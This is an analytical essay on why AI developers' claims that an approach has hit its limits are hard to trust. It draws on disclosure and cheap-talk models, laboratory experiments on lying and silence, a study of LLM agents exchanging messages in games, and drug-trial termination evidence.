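Unravelling also depends on everyone knowing that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Economists associate his paper with the explanation that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one.

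Suppose that three in four developers have evidence about θ, and the rest can't prove that they have none. Developers with evidence then publish it only if θ is above 1/3. A quarter of all developers are silent because they have no evidence, and their θ averages 1/2. Another quarter are silent because their evidence is poor, and their θ averages 1/6. Investors therefore assume that a silent developer's θ is 1/3, so a developer with evidence of a lower value does better by staying silent. Lack of evidence becomes a less believable explanation for silence over time, since a company that finished an enormous training run a year ago can't plausibly claim to have no results.

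In 1983, Robert Verrecchia argued that firms may also stay silent because published results can help competitors. Lecture slides by Zhu explain that traders then can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or good news that isn't good enough to make up for the loss from publishing it. A developer that loses 0.2 by publishing does so only when θ is above 0.4. Silent developers then have an average θ of 0.2, so a developer at exactly 0.4 gets 0.2 whether it publishes or not. If the loss is 0.5 or more, no developer gains by publishing.

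In the slides, this cost is the same whatever the evidence shows. That seems doubtful for AI, where a training method that works gives rivals more to copy than one that fails. If the cost is higher for good results, developers may hide their best results as well as their worst.

### Why a failure is harder to prove than a success

One working model is enough to prove that an approach can work. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) mentions Samsung's video of its folding phone and SpaceX's rocket launches, which demonstrated what the companies could do without revealing how. The paper assumes, however, that a firm cannot credibly show that it has not made a breakthrough. For example, an AI developer can show outsiders the records of ten failed training runs and not mention an eleventh that succeeded.

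Even complete records prove only that one developer's attempts failed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an approach is a dead end. If it isn't, a skilled team would get it to work 70% of the time and a careless team 10% of the time. A failure by the skilled team raises the probability of a dead end from 30% to 59%, and a failure by the careless team raises it only to 32%, though both teams' records may be genuine. To convince anyone, the developer has to show that it did the work well, which is much harder for outsiders to judge than whether a finished model performs well.

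A developer that wanted rivals to abandon an approach could even test it half-heartedly, with too little data and tuning, and publish the real results. Every figure would be true, so the developer would be telling a selective truth and backing it with evidence.

Without proof, a reported failure is cheap talk. In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) study firms that compete to be first to invest in a project, and assume that a firm can report only failures that really happened. They point out that otherwise firms would always pretend to know that the project fails, to discourage their rivals, and nobody would learn anything.

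### Dead ends that stay hidden

A developer that could prove a line of research is a dead end may still prefer not to. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms, one faster than the other, that start on the same risky line of research. That line leads to either a valuable discovery or a dead end, and a firm finds out which only when its own work produces a result. A second, safe line offers a smaller but certain payoff. The first firm to succeed on a line takes the whole prize. Successes are public because the winner needs a patent, but neither firm can see which line the other is working on or whether it has hit a dead end.

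A firm that hits a dead end moves to the safe line and keeps quiet, because it has the safe line to itself while its rival keeps working on the dead end. With the values Akcigit and Liu chose to represent drug companies, the safe line is worth 87% of its net prize to the slower firm if it works there alone, and 27% if the faster firm works there too.

Secrecy wastes effort in two ways. A firm can keep searching a line that its rival already knows is a dead end, and it can give up on a good line because it hears nothing from its rival. In the drug example, the risky line has a 17% chance of being good. After 36 months, public silence from the faster firm is about 3.3 times as likely if the line is a dead end as if it is good, because a firm that had found something good would have patented it, while one that had hit a dead end might have switched to the safe line without saying so. The slower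 firm therefore lowers its estimate from 17% to about 6% and switches to the safe line. The faster firm stays on the risky line until it gets a result or sees one.

In their simulations, firms that keep their findings secret together spend an average of 14.9 years of risky research and $499 million on each successful drug. If they share their findings, the averages fall to 11 years and $382 million. Secrecy destroys about 12% of the joint value of the research, even when the net return on the safe line is a single dollar. A firm would lose nothing by admitting a dead end if the safe line were worthless, but if the line has any value, the firm prefers to hide the dead end, however much its rival loses. These figures come from a simple calibration, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for estimating its size in any real industry.

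If rivals were the only audience, true claims of limits would be rare, because the developers best placed to announce a dead end would have the most reason to keep it to themselves. A developer that volunteers such a claim probably has another motive. It may need to explain a change of plan to investors, or it may have found that the approach works and want rivals to avoid it.

Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report dead ends. Both firms would deposit money with a mediator. A firm that reported a dead end would receive a payment from the other's deposit, and both would then move to the safe line. The payment has to be large enough that a firm reports at once instead of keeping the safe line to itself for a while. They use a mediator because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow observed, a buyer can't judge a piece of information without learning it, and after that has no reason to pay.

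The payments can be small compared with the waste they prevent. If the net return on the safe line is $10 million, the cheapest scheme pays $4.7 million for a report from the slower firm or $1.8 million for one from the faster firm, and recovers $22 million in value. The slower firm is paid more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

The right payments depend on the details of the model, so Akcigit and Liu don't present the scheme as practical. It also requires firms to prove their dead ends with data. If AI developers can't do that, a developer that made a false report would collect the fee and also send its rival away from an approach that works.

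### When news of progress deters a rival, and when it spurs one

When a developer claims that an approach has hit its limits, rivals learn something about the developer's own position as well as about the approach, and their reaction may depend on which they focus on. Most models of disclosure in research races deal instead with firms' reports of progress.

*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leading firm that has an interim result and decides whether to continue and whether to publish. Publishing may help the follower catch up, but it also convinces the follower that the leader is committed. Suppose finishing the work costs 0.6 and a firm sharing the market keeps 80% of what it would earn alone. In Gill's equations, the follower then needs an interim result of at least 0.2 to justify continuing alone, and at least 0.5 if the leader also continues.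 The leader's commitment therefore drives out only followers with results between 0.2 and 0.5. Gill suggests Boeing may have been attempting something similar when it gave its planned 7E7 airliner an official designation in 2003, five years before the aircraft was due to enter service.

Gill finds that, when competition is fairly weak and development costs are moderate, a leader with poor results drops the project and says nothing. A leader with promising results publishes them, but one with very good results keeps them secret unless rivals could learn very little from them. An outsider who hears nothing from the leader can't tell whether it has failed or is far ahead.

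How a rival responds also depends on how far it has got. In Kocourek's model, a firm needs two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each firm chooses how hard to work. He solves a version in which both firms can see each other's progress. Setting the prize and the cost of effort to 1 and the discount rate to 10% in his equations gives these levels of effort:

| The firm's own position | Effort if the rival has no breakthrough | Effort if the rival has one |
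|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough yet | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A rival's success discourages a firm that is still at the start but spurs on a firm that has made the same progress as the rival. Kocourek finds that when progress is private, a firm reveals its first breakthrough immediately only if the research is so difficult that the rival is probably still stuck. If the research is easy, the firm never reveals the breakthrough. At intermediate difficulty, each successful firm would like to reveal its success but prefers to wait for the other to go first.

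A firm may also hide a success so that its rival wastes effort repeating the work. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, consider firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. Suppose the old technology takes five years on average, finding the new one takes two and a half, and finishing the product with it takes one more. At the start, looking for the new technology makes sense. But if a rival already has it, a firm has a one-in-seven chance of winning the race if it keeps looking and a one-in-six chance if it switches to the old technology, so the rival gains by hiding its discovery.

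In Kim and Poggi's model, firms can patent the new technology and license it, which would speed up everyone's work. They find that firms prefer to keep it secret when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects a firm that has independently discovered what another firm patents. AI developers who expect an enormous prize from being first meet the first condition, regardless of how patent law applies to their methods.

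In these models, news of success deters a rival that is far behind or faces high costs, and spurs one that still has a good chance of catching up. After a claim of limits, by contrast, rivals will leave the approach if they think it has failed, but may try harder if they think only the leading developer has stalled. A developer that wants to deter them therefore has to persuade them that the approach itself has failed, which is harder to prove than its own failure.

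### When more disclosure doesn't help

Akcigit and Liu's results suggest that firms should report their failures, and some regulators require drug companies to do so. Bobtcheff and colleagues show why such reporting may achieve less than expected. In their model, several firms watch for signs that a shared project is bad, and the first to invest takes all the revenue if the project is good. If failures stay private, a firm that is first has reason to worry that the others held back after seeing a failure. This winner's curse makes firms wait longer before they invest.

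Suppose two firms compete to invest in a project that costs 0.7, pays 1 if it is good, and has a 50% chance of being good. If it is bad, each firm discovers this at a rate of 0.8 a year. When both firms disclose every failure, they are ready to invest after about six months without bad news. When neither discloses anything, the earliest investment comes after about 13 months. Disclosure speeds up learning, but competition makes the firms invest sooner instead of learning more first. With or without disclosure, they invest when the project is 70% likely to be good, so they just break even, and one of them ends up investing in 43% of bad projects.

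Disclosure can make matters worse if one firm reports fewer of its failures than the other. That firm learns more from its rival than the rival learns from it. The rival becomes cautious, which gives the better-informed firm time to check the project more thoroughly. A rule that raises both firms' disclosure by the same amount reduces that time. Such a rule lowers the firms' joint profits when the runner-up gets little or nothing, but it can raise them when the runner-up does fairly well.

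Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore favour a moderate reward for disclosure, one that makes each firm equally likely to commit to full disclosure or to none. One firm then often discloses while the other doesn't, which is the best outcome in their model. They measure welfare mainly by the firms' profits. A government that cared more than the firms about avoiding bad projects would prefer secrecy because it causes delay, while one that wanted results quickly would prefer disclosure.

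### Warnings that reveal progress

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers an AI laboratory that has evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes the evidence, outsiders can defend themselves, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But rivals may infer that the laboratory is ahead, since advanced projects are more likely to find such dangers. Ding's opening example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, though it also reported the model's capabilities directly.

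In the model, the laboratory's research is either advanced or not, and only the laboratory knows which. A warning is worth b to it, mostly because it reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt everyone. Reporting also reduces its payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. If the rival speeds up its research in response, the laboratory loses K_H if its research is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, if not. The rival sees whether there is a warning and speeds up only if it thinks the probability that the laboratory is advanced is at least u.

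Let q be the share of laboratories with evidence of danger that are advanced. Take q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, b = 1.4 and C = 4. If laboratories published such evidence at random, a warning would mean a 60% chance that the sender was advanced, and the rival would always speed up. But laboratories choose whether to warn, and they take the rival's response into account. A laboratory warns if its reporting cost is below b minus the loss it expects from that response:

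| How often the rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Share of warnings from advanced laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35% | 35% | 60% |
| Half the time | 10% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Always | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The percentages cover only laboratories that have evidence of danger. If the rival never responded, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so it would want to respond. If it always responded, no advanced laboratory would warn, and it would have nothing to chase. At half the time, the share is exactly 40% and the rival is indifferent, so this is the equilibrium. Ding gives a general formula for the value of a warning at which the rival begins to respond every time:

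b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8

Below that threshold, the rival speeds up with probability b/b†, here 1.4/2.8, or one half.

Suppose a government wants more warnings and offers to pay for them, which raises b to 1.8. Out of 1,000 laboratories with evidence of danger, 193 would now warn instead of 150, but the rival would speed up after 64% of warnings instead of 50%. The share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories would stay at 40%. An official who checked only the number and quality of the warnings would therefore see an improvement and miss that the rival speeds up more often.

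A confidential channel to the defenders works better in this model. If b stays at 1.4 and a confidential report is worth 1.2 to the laboratory, the rival speeds up after only 10% of public warnings. About 30% of advanced laboratories then report the danger, either publicly or confidentially, up from 10%, because those with the most to lose can report it without alerting the rival.

Ding's model concerns proven dangers, so only part of it applies to claims of limits, mainly the lesson that developers who choose to speak are not a random sample of those with something to say, and that rivals should allow for this. Proving a limit might also reveal a developer's progress, because only a developer that had trained a very large model could show that such models disappoint.

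A claim of limits, however, doesn't help anyone repair software, so the developer must benefit from speaking in some other way, perhaps by explaining a change of strategy to investors. If rivals believed the claim, they would also find the approach less attractive, which might outweigh anything they learned about the developer's progress. Most claims of limits come without proof, so rivals must first decide whether to believe them, which the rival Ding describes never has to do. Ding adds that if the leader's advantage is too large to overcome, news of its progress discourages the rival instead of spurring it.

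### Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how such knowledge affects safety. In its model, two states race to build a powerful technology. Each has some research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. Caution lowers a state's chance of winning, but a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms both.

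When capabilities are public, states that are far apart in capability compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader can be careful and still expect to win. States that are close cut safety to get ahead. The balance between these effects depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, and with the rivals' enmity at 0.9 out of 1, a leader whose capability is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, while one that is only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster if it wins.

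When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states, which suspect that they are behind and take risks to compensate. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer once a performance lead of 0.1 gives more than a 65% chance of winning. If AI developers believe that whoever is slightly ahead will win almost everything, showing them that they are nearly level could be dangerous.

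Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States couldn't check this, believed it was behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet leadership had proved its claims, but the Soviet Union had no such arsenal to show. They attribute the American response to the launch of Sputnik, which was a public demonstration, to how close the two countries were in the race. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

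States in this model don't choose what to reveal and can't mislead each other, so it doesn't directly cover false claims. It does suggest that how a claim of limits affects safety depends on how rivals interpret it. If they conclude that the leader has stalled and they have nearly caught up, they may cut corners to overtake it. But if they conclude that extra effort on the approach no longer gives much of a lead, the race becomes less decisive and they have less to gain from taking risks.

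## Laboratory experiments on lying, trust and silence

In the models, listeners know what a speaker wants and correct for it. Economists test whether people do this by having volunteers play the same games for money. Cai and Wang ran one of the best-known tests, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and reported it in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; final version 2006).

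In each round, a computer draws a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and shows it only to the sender. The sender passes on a number, true or false, and the receiver then picks a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earns most by matching the secret number. The sender earns most if the receiver's pick is higher than the secret number by a fixed amount, the bias, which both players know. The sender is like a developer talking up its approach to investors. A developer that wants rivals to invest less is like a sender who earns most if the pick is too low by that amount.

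The three main sessions had 28 to 32 students each. Nobody played with the same partner twice, so students had nothing to gain from building a reputation. Both players saw the true number after every round. In the longest session, which lasted up to two and a half hours, students earned between $12.70 and $45.10 on top of a $5 fee.

The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

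| Bias | Secret number and message, theory | Same, experiment | Message and receiver's pick, theory | Same, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the bias grew, senders revealed less and receivers trusted them less, as the theory predicts. At a bias of 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. But the students' messages still carried some information, and receivers relied on them. Economists call this overcommunication.

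### What trusting too much cost

At a bias of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always picked 5 could expect about 71.6 points a round. The actual receivers averaged 65.8, so they would have done better by ignoring the messages. Senders averaged 36.9 points, compared with the 29.5 they would have earned from babbling.

A better listener could have made a profit, however. For the longest session, Cai and Wang calculated what different habits would have earned against the messages that senders really sent. Believing everything would have earned 58.2 points a round, ignoring everything 71.6, and the best possible response to each message 76.6. The 580 rounds played at this bias show where the receivers went wrong:

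| Number sent | Times sent | Average secret number | Average pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Senders wanted receivers to pick high numbers, so 9 was the self-serving message. A receiver who heard 9 should have raised the probability that the secret number was 7 or 9 from 39% to 53%. A message of 1 went against the sender's interest, and a receiver who heard it should have raised the probability of a 1 or a 3 from 41% to 74%. Receivers interpreted the rare 1s well but trusted the common 9s too much.

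Only a few people were consistently naive. Of the 32 students in the longest session, 2 nearly always told the truth as senders, 8 added the bias to the true number, 10 sent 9 whatever the truth was, and 4 chose the most profitable lies. The other 8 followed no clear pattern. As receivers, only 3 students regularly believed what they were told: the 2 truth-tellers and one student who usually sent 9 as a sender.

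### Which findings hold up

Blume, Lai and Lim (2020) surveyed this research and report that experiments have found overcommunication from the start. They mention one exception, a study in which people traded cheap-talk information in a market and communicated less than predicted. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found overcommunication in Taiwan too, though behaviour came closer to the theory when they cut the number of possible states from five to three.

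Experiments have also supported the prediction that senders with a larger bias convey less information, but they have not found the intervals of Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, senders tend to add something to the true figure, which lets an alert receiver learn more than the equilibrium allows.

Researchers disagree about why people overcommunicate. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish two possible explanations, a dislike of lying and a failure to think far enough ahead about how others will react. Blume and colleagues report Daniel Wood's estimates that both play a role, but that limited reasoning plays a larger one. The difference matters for AI companies because good analysts can make up for limited reasoning, but hiring them doesn't change how honest the people who speak for a company are.

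### What a lie is worth, and whom it hurts

Blume and colleagues credit Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment with starting the modern study of lying. His senders knew of two ways to divide some money, A and B. The receivers had to choose between them without knowing the amounts. Each sender told the receiver which option would pay the receiver more, and could gain by naming the wrong one. Gneezy ran three versions with 75 pairs in each:

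| Sender's gain if the lie works | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

Raising the harm to the other person halved the lying, and raising the gain tripled it. Nearly half the senders told the truth even when a lie would have earned them $10, which supports Kartik's assumption that people are reluctant to lie even if nobody can punish them. Some of these senders, however, may have expected to be disbelieved and told the truth to mislead. Receivers knew nothing about the sender's incentives, and about 78% of them followed the message. Someone who hears an AI executive interviewed on the radio is in roughly the same position.

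*The Aversion to Lying* (Lundquist et al., 2009) found that people are more reluctant to tell bigger lies, and that participants lied least when they could word their own messages. This is some reason to trust an engineer's unrehearsed answer more than a prepared statement, although an engineer can be wrong about what the company knows.

Earlier experiments found that punishment doesn't always reduce deception, but Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2017) reduced it substantially by allowing severe sanctions that cost the punisher nothing. The sanctions worked about as well when the receiver had only a 50% chance of finding out what the sender had done. But someone misled by a developer's claim that an approach has hit its limits would find it expensive to pursue the developer, and the chance of proving what the developer knew may be far below 50%.

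### Listeners who don't suspect silence

In theory, if everyone knows that a speaker has evidence, the speaker should disclose it, because listeners will take silence as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with senders who could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing. When asked how they expected receivers to respond, senders were right on average, so those who stayed silent had good reason to think it would work.

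The earlier example of investors and the promise of an approach, θ, shows how much this lets a developer hide. Suppose all developers can prove their θ, but half of investors take silence to mean an average approach, 0.5, while the other half correctly infer the average θ of the silent developers. If developers care about the average opinion, those with θ below 1/3 now stay silent. Their average θ is 1/6, so the trusting investors overestimate it threefold.

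Listeners can be just as slow to react to a vague answer. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters, described by Blume and colleagues, one player learned whether the conditions for a joint investment were low, intermediate or high, and told the other. When only precise messages were available, players who saw "intermediate" often lied and said "high". When vague messages were also available, players used them for the intermediate case instead of lying, and were precise about the low and high cases. A vague message therefore revealed that conditions were intermediate, but the other players didn't notice, so being vague continued to work.

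Evidence that listeners can check helps. Frechette (2017) presented experiments in which senders revealed more when messages were verifiable, and receivers responded more to those messages.

### Two audiences, and two speakers

Marco Battaglini and Uliana Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's model of a speaker with two audiences. According to Blume and colleagues, each session had two parts. In one, a sender who knew which of two states was true advised a single receiver over 18 rounds with varying payoffs. In the other, which had 20 rounds, the sender made one public statement to two receivers.

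Adding the second receiver had the effects the model predicts. In cases of mutual discipline, senders told the truth in public even though, in theory, neither receiver could have trusted them in private. In cases of subversion, the second receiver's presence destroyed communication that would have worked with the first alone. This is some evidence that a developer's public statements can become more or less honest when rivals are listening as well as investors. However, the players could see what each outcome would pay, whereas outsiders have to guess what a developer stands to gain from each audience.

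Hearing from more than one speaker can help too. Lai, Lim and Wang found that receivers could learn more from two senders than from one when the question had two dimensions, especially if each sender shared the receiver's interest on one of them. William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon let two senders with undisclosed biases report on a single number between −100 and 100. Receivers did well by averaging the two reports, which works if the exaggerations roughly cancel out. If AI developers all want investors to keep paying for larger models, the average of their statements will be biased too.

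### Whether experience cures trust

Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds. The correlation between the message and the receiver's pick was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six, so if anything receivers became more trusting. Receivers saw the truth every time, but only for their own games.

Andreas Blume and three co-authors gave people more to learn from by having six senders and six receivers meet repeatedly over 60 rounds and showing everyone what the whole group of senders had done before. Cai and Wang report that the senders became more sophisticated and the receivers less gullible, but according to the survey, some naive behaviour survived. In the game with the strongest conflict of interest, one type of sender still got its favourite outcome every time in the last five rounds, which no equilibrium allows. Receivers kept following recommendations even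 when the recommendation itself showed that they shouldn't.

Experience changed behavior more in other games. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, senders exaggerated more and more over 24 or 32 rounds, until communication began to break down. Battaglini and Makarov found that experience tended to bring play closer to what theory predicts.

Experience as a seller may not be enough to make buyers sceptical. Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz had students trade an asset whose quality only the seller knew, with every student alternating between selling and buying for 22 rounds. In theory, buyers should ignore the sellers' descriptions and no trade should take place. Buyers often believed the descriptions and paid more than the asset was worth, although they had been sellers a round earlier. Each buyer faced a single seller, so a more sceptical buyer could not push the price down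 for everyone.

### Cheap talk between AI agents

Companies now use AI agents to read and analyse what their competitors publish, so the listener may not be a person. In September 2026, Lorè and colleagues tested how cheap talk affects agents built on four small open language models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters). Pairs of agents played 19,200 ten-round games. In each round, each agent chose option A or B and received 0, 1, 3 or 5 points depending on both choices. In half the games, each agent first sent the other a one-sentence message.

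In the study, agents changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Average scores were also higher with messages, by 0.4 to 1 point a round depending on the game. Much of the drop in switching came from Qwen and Granite, which without messages switched between the two options more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one option was always better. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made the agents significantly less steady.

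Some of the effect did not depend on the content of the messages. Lorè and colleagues replayed the agents' decisions with unrelated text in place of the partner's message. The unrelated text steadied Falcon's choices about as much as a real message did, and Qwen's more than half as much. But when they labelled the same text as coming from the partner, all four models' choices became less steady.

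The agents in this study had no private facts. Both saw the same table of points, and their messages were about what they would do next. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would lie about its developer's research, or believe a rival's agent that lied about its own. Testing that would require giving one agent a fact that the other needs, as in Cai and Wang's game. The models are also far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and stronger models may handle messages differently.

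### From students to companies

An AI developer might gain billions from a lie, far more than the few dollars students stood to gain in these experiments. Gneezy's results suggest that people lie more when they stand to gain more, though he varied the gain only between $1 and $10. Companies also have lawyers who review public statements, which probably makes flat lies rarer and vague answers more common. Vague answers could still mislead people if they interpret them as badly as Serra-Garcia's listeners did.

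Rivals and professional investors who hear these claims have more practice and more money at stake than the students did. Those who believe too much lose money, and they can hire someone more suspicious. But the experiments in which people became less trusting gave them quick and frequent feedback, which claims of limits rarely bring. Rivals get some feedback within months from their own training runs, so they probably behave most like the theory's sophisticated listeners, and investors less so.

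Most citizens have even less to go on than Cai and Wang's receivers, who knew the sender's bias exactly and learned the truth within minutes. A citizen who wrongly believes that AI has stalled may never find out that he was misled, and he suffers no immediate harm from the mistake. Companies also make honest mistakes, and the possibility of error may not make people more cautious. When Cai and Wang gave 48 students a version in which one in ten of the sender's numbers was a random draw, receivers trusted the messages about as much as before.

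## Statistical evidence from drug development, patents and software

Drug companies have more at stake than students in laboratory experiments, who lose a few dollars if they believe a false message. A company that misjudges a rival can lose the cost of a mid-stage trial, estimated at $13 million to $80 million. Drug development is also the best-measured research race. Companies must register most trials publicly and usually announce when they abandon a drug, so researchers can see who is working on what and when someone gives up.

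### What drug companies do when a rival gives up

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug aimed at one disease. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, and about 16% of the projects that reach it win approval.

When a rival's drug fails, a company has one competitor fewer if the two drugs were for the same disease, but it has reason to doubt its own drug if both worked through the same biological mechanism. Krieger sorted failures by what the two projects had in common. He then estimated how much more often companies dropped their own projects in the two quarters after the news than they dropped projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose rivals had not just failed.

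| What the failed drug had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate of dropping projects |
|---|---|
| Disease and mechanism | +109% |
| Mechanism only | +17% |
| Disease only | No clear change |

The first figure applies to a low base rate, since companies dropped only 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. At that rate, they would drop about 2.4% of projects within six months without any news, and about 5% after a close rival failed. So about 19 in 20 companies continued for at least six months after a close rival's failure. Krieger estimates that learning from rivals accounted for 129 of the 2,550 terminations in his data and redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. His figures can't show whether the companies that quit were right to do so.

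Coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the effect, although two drugs that share a mechanism might fail independently at about the same time, which would look like one company learning from the other. Krieger found no rise in terminations during the three quarters before a rival's announcement. The effect was also similar among projects in their first 18 months of phase II, when most companies would not yet have had their own results because the median trial took two and a half years.

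Companies with more evidence of their own responded less to rivals' failures. The failure of a rival's phase II project had no observed effect on projects in phase III, the last and largest stage of testing. An AI developer whose own large training runs are still yielding improvements is in a similar position.

Companies also reacted less when they could expect more news soon. A failure in a different disease raised the rate at which companies dropped projects by 85% when few other projects were testing the same mechanism, but by only about 7% when many were.

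### Why quitting is more believable than talk

In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug of the same type, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another such drug, which it had obtained through a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Incyte is very unlikely to have abandoned a promising drug just to mislead these two rivals. By Krieger's figures, a company that tried this with a typical phase II project would give up a 16% chance of an approved drug to make each close rival about 2.5 percentage points more likely to quit within six months. Quitting is therefore a costly signal, worth sending only if a company has lost faith in its project or has a better use for the money.

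Rivals reacted about as strongly to terminations without a press release as to those with one, so publicity doesn't seem to explain their reaction. The incentives make it fairly safe to infer that quitting persuades rivals more than talk does, but Krieger did not compare companies that quit with companies that called their approach a failure and kept pursuing it.

An AI developer loses less by quitting than a drug company does. A developer that cancels a large training run can use the same computers for something else and start the run again next quarter. It can also falsely announce that it has stopped, since no outsider keeps a list of training runs. Even in the drug industry, some companies keep what Krieger calls zombie projects on their books for years without advancing them or admitting that they are dead.

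### Results that companies must publish, and results they can hold back

A 2007 US law required drug companies to publish detailed trial results, including from failed trials. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies then suspended significantly more ongoing projects and started fewer new ones. They compared companies that differed in how much they could learn about rivals before the law, and concluded that companies did so mainly because they learned from others' failures. The law matters here because companies that must publish all their trial results can't select the ones that suit them.

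Many companies didn't comply. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) cites an analysis of 5,600 trials, which found that only 22% had reported results two years after they ended. Companies could therefore still choose whether to report results, and *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) examines how competition affects that choice.

Competitive diseases differ from others in many ways, which makes the effect of competition hard to isolate. Kao's earlier version therefore uses the dates when the US regulator approved a rival's drug that had priority review, a status for promising drugs. Companies can't predict the exact date of an approval, so a change in their behaviour just afterwards is probably a response to the new competitor. After a rival's approval, a company was 13% less likely to report its trial results. A company that would have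 reported 50 trials out of 100 would report 43 or 44.

The decline in reporting affected both strong and weak projects, so companies were not simply hiding bad drugs. Suppose half of all trials succeed, and companies report 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Of 200 trials, 20 successes and 60 failures stay hidden, so an unreported trial has a 75% chance of being a failure. If competition lowers both reporting rates by 13%, about 30 successes and 65 failures stay hidden, and the chance falls to 68%. Unreported trials are then more common, but each is slightly weaker evidence of failure.

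AI developers face strong competition and have no comparable duty to report failed training runs, so their silence is probably even harder to interpret. However, Kao's results concern evidence about particular drugs, and a developer might be more willing to discuss a general approach than a particular model.

A company that must publish bad news can still try to soften it. Enache, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Counterpoised Disclosure*, study biotechnology companies that volunteer other information to limit the damage when they have to announce milestones such as a regulator's decision on a drug. An AI developer required to report a failed training run could do the same, so outsiders might receive the bad news alongside information chosen to soften it.

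### When a rival's progress deters and when it encourages

The companies in Krieger's study were responding to failure, while Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, looked at what happens after good news. A company that starts an early trial in patients reveals an interim success, because the drug must first have done well enough in laboratory and animal tests.

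Other companies invested less in that area of medicine when a strong rival disclosed such a trial, and more when a weak rival did. This fits models of research races in which news of progress discourages a company that is far behind and spurs one that can still win. An exciting discovery about a disease can't easily explain the drop in investment after strong rivals' disclosures, because a discovery that led everybody to start trials at once would raise investment whoever disclosed first.

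If AI developers behave like drug companies, a start-up's news of a successful large model would therefore attract the leading developers to the method, while the same news from a leading developer would drive start-ups away. Zhang's evidence doesn't cover pessimistic announcements. A strong developer's claim that an approach has hit its limits probably deserves more weight than a weak developer's, because a skilled team's failure is better evidence about the approach. That gives the strong developer's rivals a reason to check the claim as well as to heed it.

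### What AI development lacks

The most obvious difference is that AI development has no registry. Bobtcheff and colleagues contrast drug companies, which often announce that they have ended a project, with scientists, who hardly know whether others are still working on an unpublished project or have secretly given up. They cite a finding that studies with null results are 40% less likely to be published. AI developers are more like the scientists. A rival may learn from departing staff or rumours that a large training run went badly, but it won't find a dated notice giving the reason.

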